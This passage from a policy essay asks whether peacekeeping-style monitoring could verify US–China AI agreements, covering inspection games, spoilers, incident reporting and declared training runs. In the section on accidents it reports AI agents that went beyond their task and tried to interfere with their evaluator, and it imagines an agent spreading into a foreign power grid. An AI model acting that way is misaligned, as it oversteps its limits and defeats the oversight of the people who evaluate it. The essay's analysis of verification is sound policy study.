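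Ceasefires can have this problem too. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the war. The later peace treaty guarded against surprise attacks by keeping the two armies far apart, and an AI agreement could also give countries more time to respond. In Gan's model the time for a response shrinks, which a freeze on new chips, for example, would prevent. Gan also finds that a verified promise by both countries to do more safety research would keep the main agreement going until month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

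Daley doubts that a country would sign at all if it expected a lead to be lasting and decisive, because the leader would have no reason to give its rival a warning. Governments are therefore likely to accept mostly agreements where discovering a violation late would be bad but not fatal. Even then, monitors would have to find the violation before the developer had finished the model and copied it.

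### What inspectors would learn

Ceasefire observers often count tanks that the other army has already counted, but inspectors in an AI laboratory could learn how it trains its models, which is much of what makes the laboratory valuable. Daley points out that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even summary records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better AI.

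Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology may not break the cycle, because it also makes monitors better at spying.

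How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which might require access to many military bases. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed extensive monitoring of its nuclear plants but not of the bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. A limit on training large models is more like the ban on producing material, while a limit on how armies use AI is more like the ban on making bombs.

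The comparison with ceasefires is imperfect because a data centre can do both permitted and forbidden work with the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

Both sides would have to trust a third party that saw everything, and Daley argues that an inspector's promise to ignore other secrets is not enough. The inspected country should be able to check exactly what information the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues propose a hashing device to allow this, but nobody has shown that such a system would hold up against a hostile government.

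Leaks would also weaken the agreement. In Gan's example, the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If inspectors leaked more ideas, the follower would catch up sooner and the leader would have less time to respond.

### Who else could break the agreement

In civil wars, armed factions can act as spoilers and wreck an agreement between leaders. Under an AI agreement, the spoiler could be a company that hides an incident, an employee who copies a model's weights, or a country that hosts thousands of chips but has not signed. Anyone with a powerful open model could misuse it, and neither a government nor a mission could recall the copies.

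The United States and China control their territory far better than Angola's government did in 1992. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto American licensing regime for AI models. A government that can decide which models a company releases can probably also make it keep records and admit inspectors.

The two governments may even be on the same side against some spoilers. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A monitor working on this could collect warnings from both governments and pass them on, without having to catch either one cheating. That would be a much easier job than the one peacekeepers had in Angola.

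Strong governments create a different problem, because they can cheat through a company and then blame it. Russia did something similar in eastern Ukraine by insisting that it was not a party to the war. An agreement could reduce this risk by making each government answerable for any large training run on its territory, whoever ordered it. That would be reasonable for big data centres but much harder to apply to small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use at least 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s.

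### Accidents and false suspicions

Fortna's case studies gave fairly clear evidence that missions kept skirmishes from growing, and this may be the part of peacekeeping that carries over best to AI. Wagman mentions an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If an American company's agent did something similar and ended up inside a Chinese electricity company's network, Beijing might suspect an American intelligence agency, while Washington might not know that anything had happened.

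Prompt notice would help, and so would a neutral team that could examine the company's records and explain what the agent had done. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours, in line with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. Wasil points to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information in a nuclear emergency and helps countries ask for assistance. Air accident investigators are another precedent. They work to prevent future crashes rather than to assign blame, so airlines have less reason to hide evidence from them.

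AI investigators would have a harder job than peacekeepers examining a shell crater, because the company that made the mistake would hold most of the evidence and could alter it. The company's first account could also be wrong without any dishonesty, as Anthropic's was when it missed a fourth incident. An agent that is still copying itself between networks could spread far in 72 hours.

A direct line between the governments could deal with the first hours, and a mission could establish the facts over the following weeks. But a direct line works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and a third party could not have made him take it.

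### What would count as success

Researchers can judge peacekeepers by counting deaths or the months until fighting resumes, but they have no comparable measure for AI agreements. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* quotes the American researcher Melanie Sisson, who finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. If a mission operated for five years without a crisis, nobody could say how many crises it had prevented.

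Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of a detector that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off. Any trained expert could check its readings against an objective standard, but no similar test shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Monitors can measure the computing power used in training, but this is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Daley notes that some models become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question, without any new training run.

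Researchers also lack a sample of AI agreements to study. Fortna had only 48 ceasefires, and AI has perhaps two governments whose agreement would matter most. They could instead test the monitors by having a cooperating country hide undeclared training runs for the monitors to find. If the monitors found 16 of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. This estimate would replace the guessed detection rate in the inspection game, although a hostile government might hide training runs better than a volunteer.

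Such tests can begin before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the nuclear test ban treaty later adopted. Daley recommends similar joint testing for AI, but in much shorter cycles because the technology changes so quickly.

### Which commitments a mission could help

The answers differ a lot between promises to report incidents, limits on use and limits on training.

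| Question | Reporting incidents | Limits on use | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would outsiders notice a violation? | Sometimes, if it causes harm abroad | Almost never | Often, if the run is large |
| Could the victim respond in time? | Usually | Perhaps not during a war | Only if a short lead is not decisive |
| What would inspectors learn? | What happened in one incident | How a military makes decisions | How a country uses its chips |
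| Who else could break it? | Companies that hide incidents | Few people outside the armed forces | Companies and countries that have not signed |
| Could a mission deter violations? | A little | Hardly at all | Possibly, for large runs |

A mission could most easily start by investigating incidents. This would mainly prevent misunderstandings, but it could also deter some concealment. A government that expects investigators to trace a cyberattack back to one of its companies has a reason to report it first, though it would have no such reason to report an accident that stayed inside the company. The parties would need to agree in advance that either could call in the investigators, and to use the procedure for minor incidents too, so that a request did not look like an accusation. Otherwise the procedure could go unused, like challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

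The most promising rule for training may be a requirement to declare large runs, which is less demanding than a limit on them. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A secretariat run by both countries would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

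If an agreement lets governments train whatever they like as long as they declare it, they gain less from hiding a run. In the inspection game, if being caught means a loss of 5, cutting the value of a hidden run from 10 to 2 lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence from 67% to 29%. This weaker agreement is easier to monitor, but it would not prevent a dangerous run, only give the other country time to prepare for it.

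Limits on military use seem poorly suited to a monitoring mission, because the evidence is hard to see and closely guarded. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for talks between the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. That may well be true of talks, but limits on military use could still be the hardest to verify.

### Building confidence without verification

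A promise between governments can be useful even if nobody verifies it. Lonergan classes the 2026 dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures and thinks the Cold War history of such measures can help judge their prospects. One encouraging example is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Their navies met every year to go through complaints, even in the early 1980s when relations were very bad, and no outside inspector took part.

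That agreement worked partly because each navy knew when the other had broken the rules, and because neither wanted a collision. Promises to report incidents that cause harm abroad have some of the same advantages. Promises to slow AI development have neither, since a violation may be secret and may greatly benefit the violator.

Wagman proposes a more ambitious agreement, in which governments that do not trust each other would agree on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating safety tests. When these signs appeared, both countries would have to slow or pause certain kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

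The pact would need monitors, by the logic of the inspection game. Outsiders might notice a sudden increase in computing power, but most other warning signs would appear first inside the companies. Wagman notes that independent evaluators in the companies would not be enough for Washington to know whether Beijing was complying.

Wagman's experience comes from the fight against money laundering, including chairing the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF members assess each other's controls and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries as riskier, so a country can face financial consequences without a Security Council vote. This model is attractive for AI because cloud providers and chip sellers could respond to a similar list. But the FATF has found it hard to use its heaviest penalty, the blacklist, against a major power. It suspended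 Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not grant Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more pessimistic, and thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present. It expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks could still make the systems in both countries safer and show each government what precautions the other is taking.

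If Carnegie is right about a particular precaution, nobody needs to deter violations of it. Both governments already have good reasons to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, for example, so an outside monitor could simply help them share what works. But each country would prefer that the other be the one to slow down. A voluntary approach does not solve that problem, which is the one governments would most need a monitor for.
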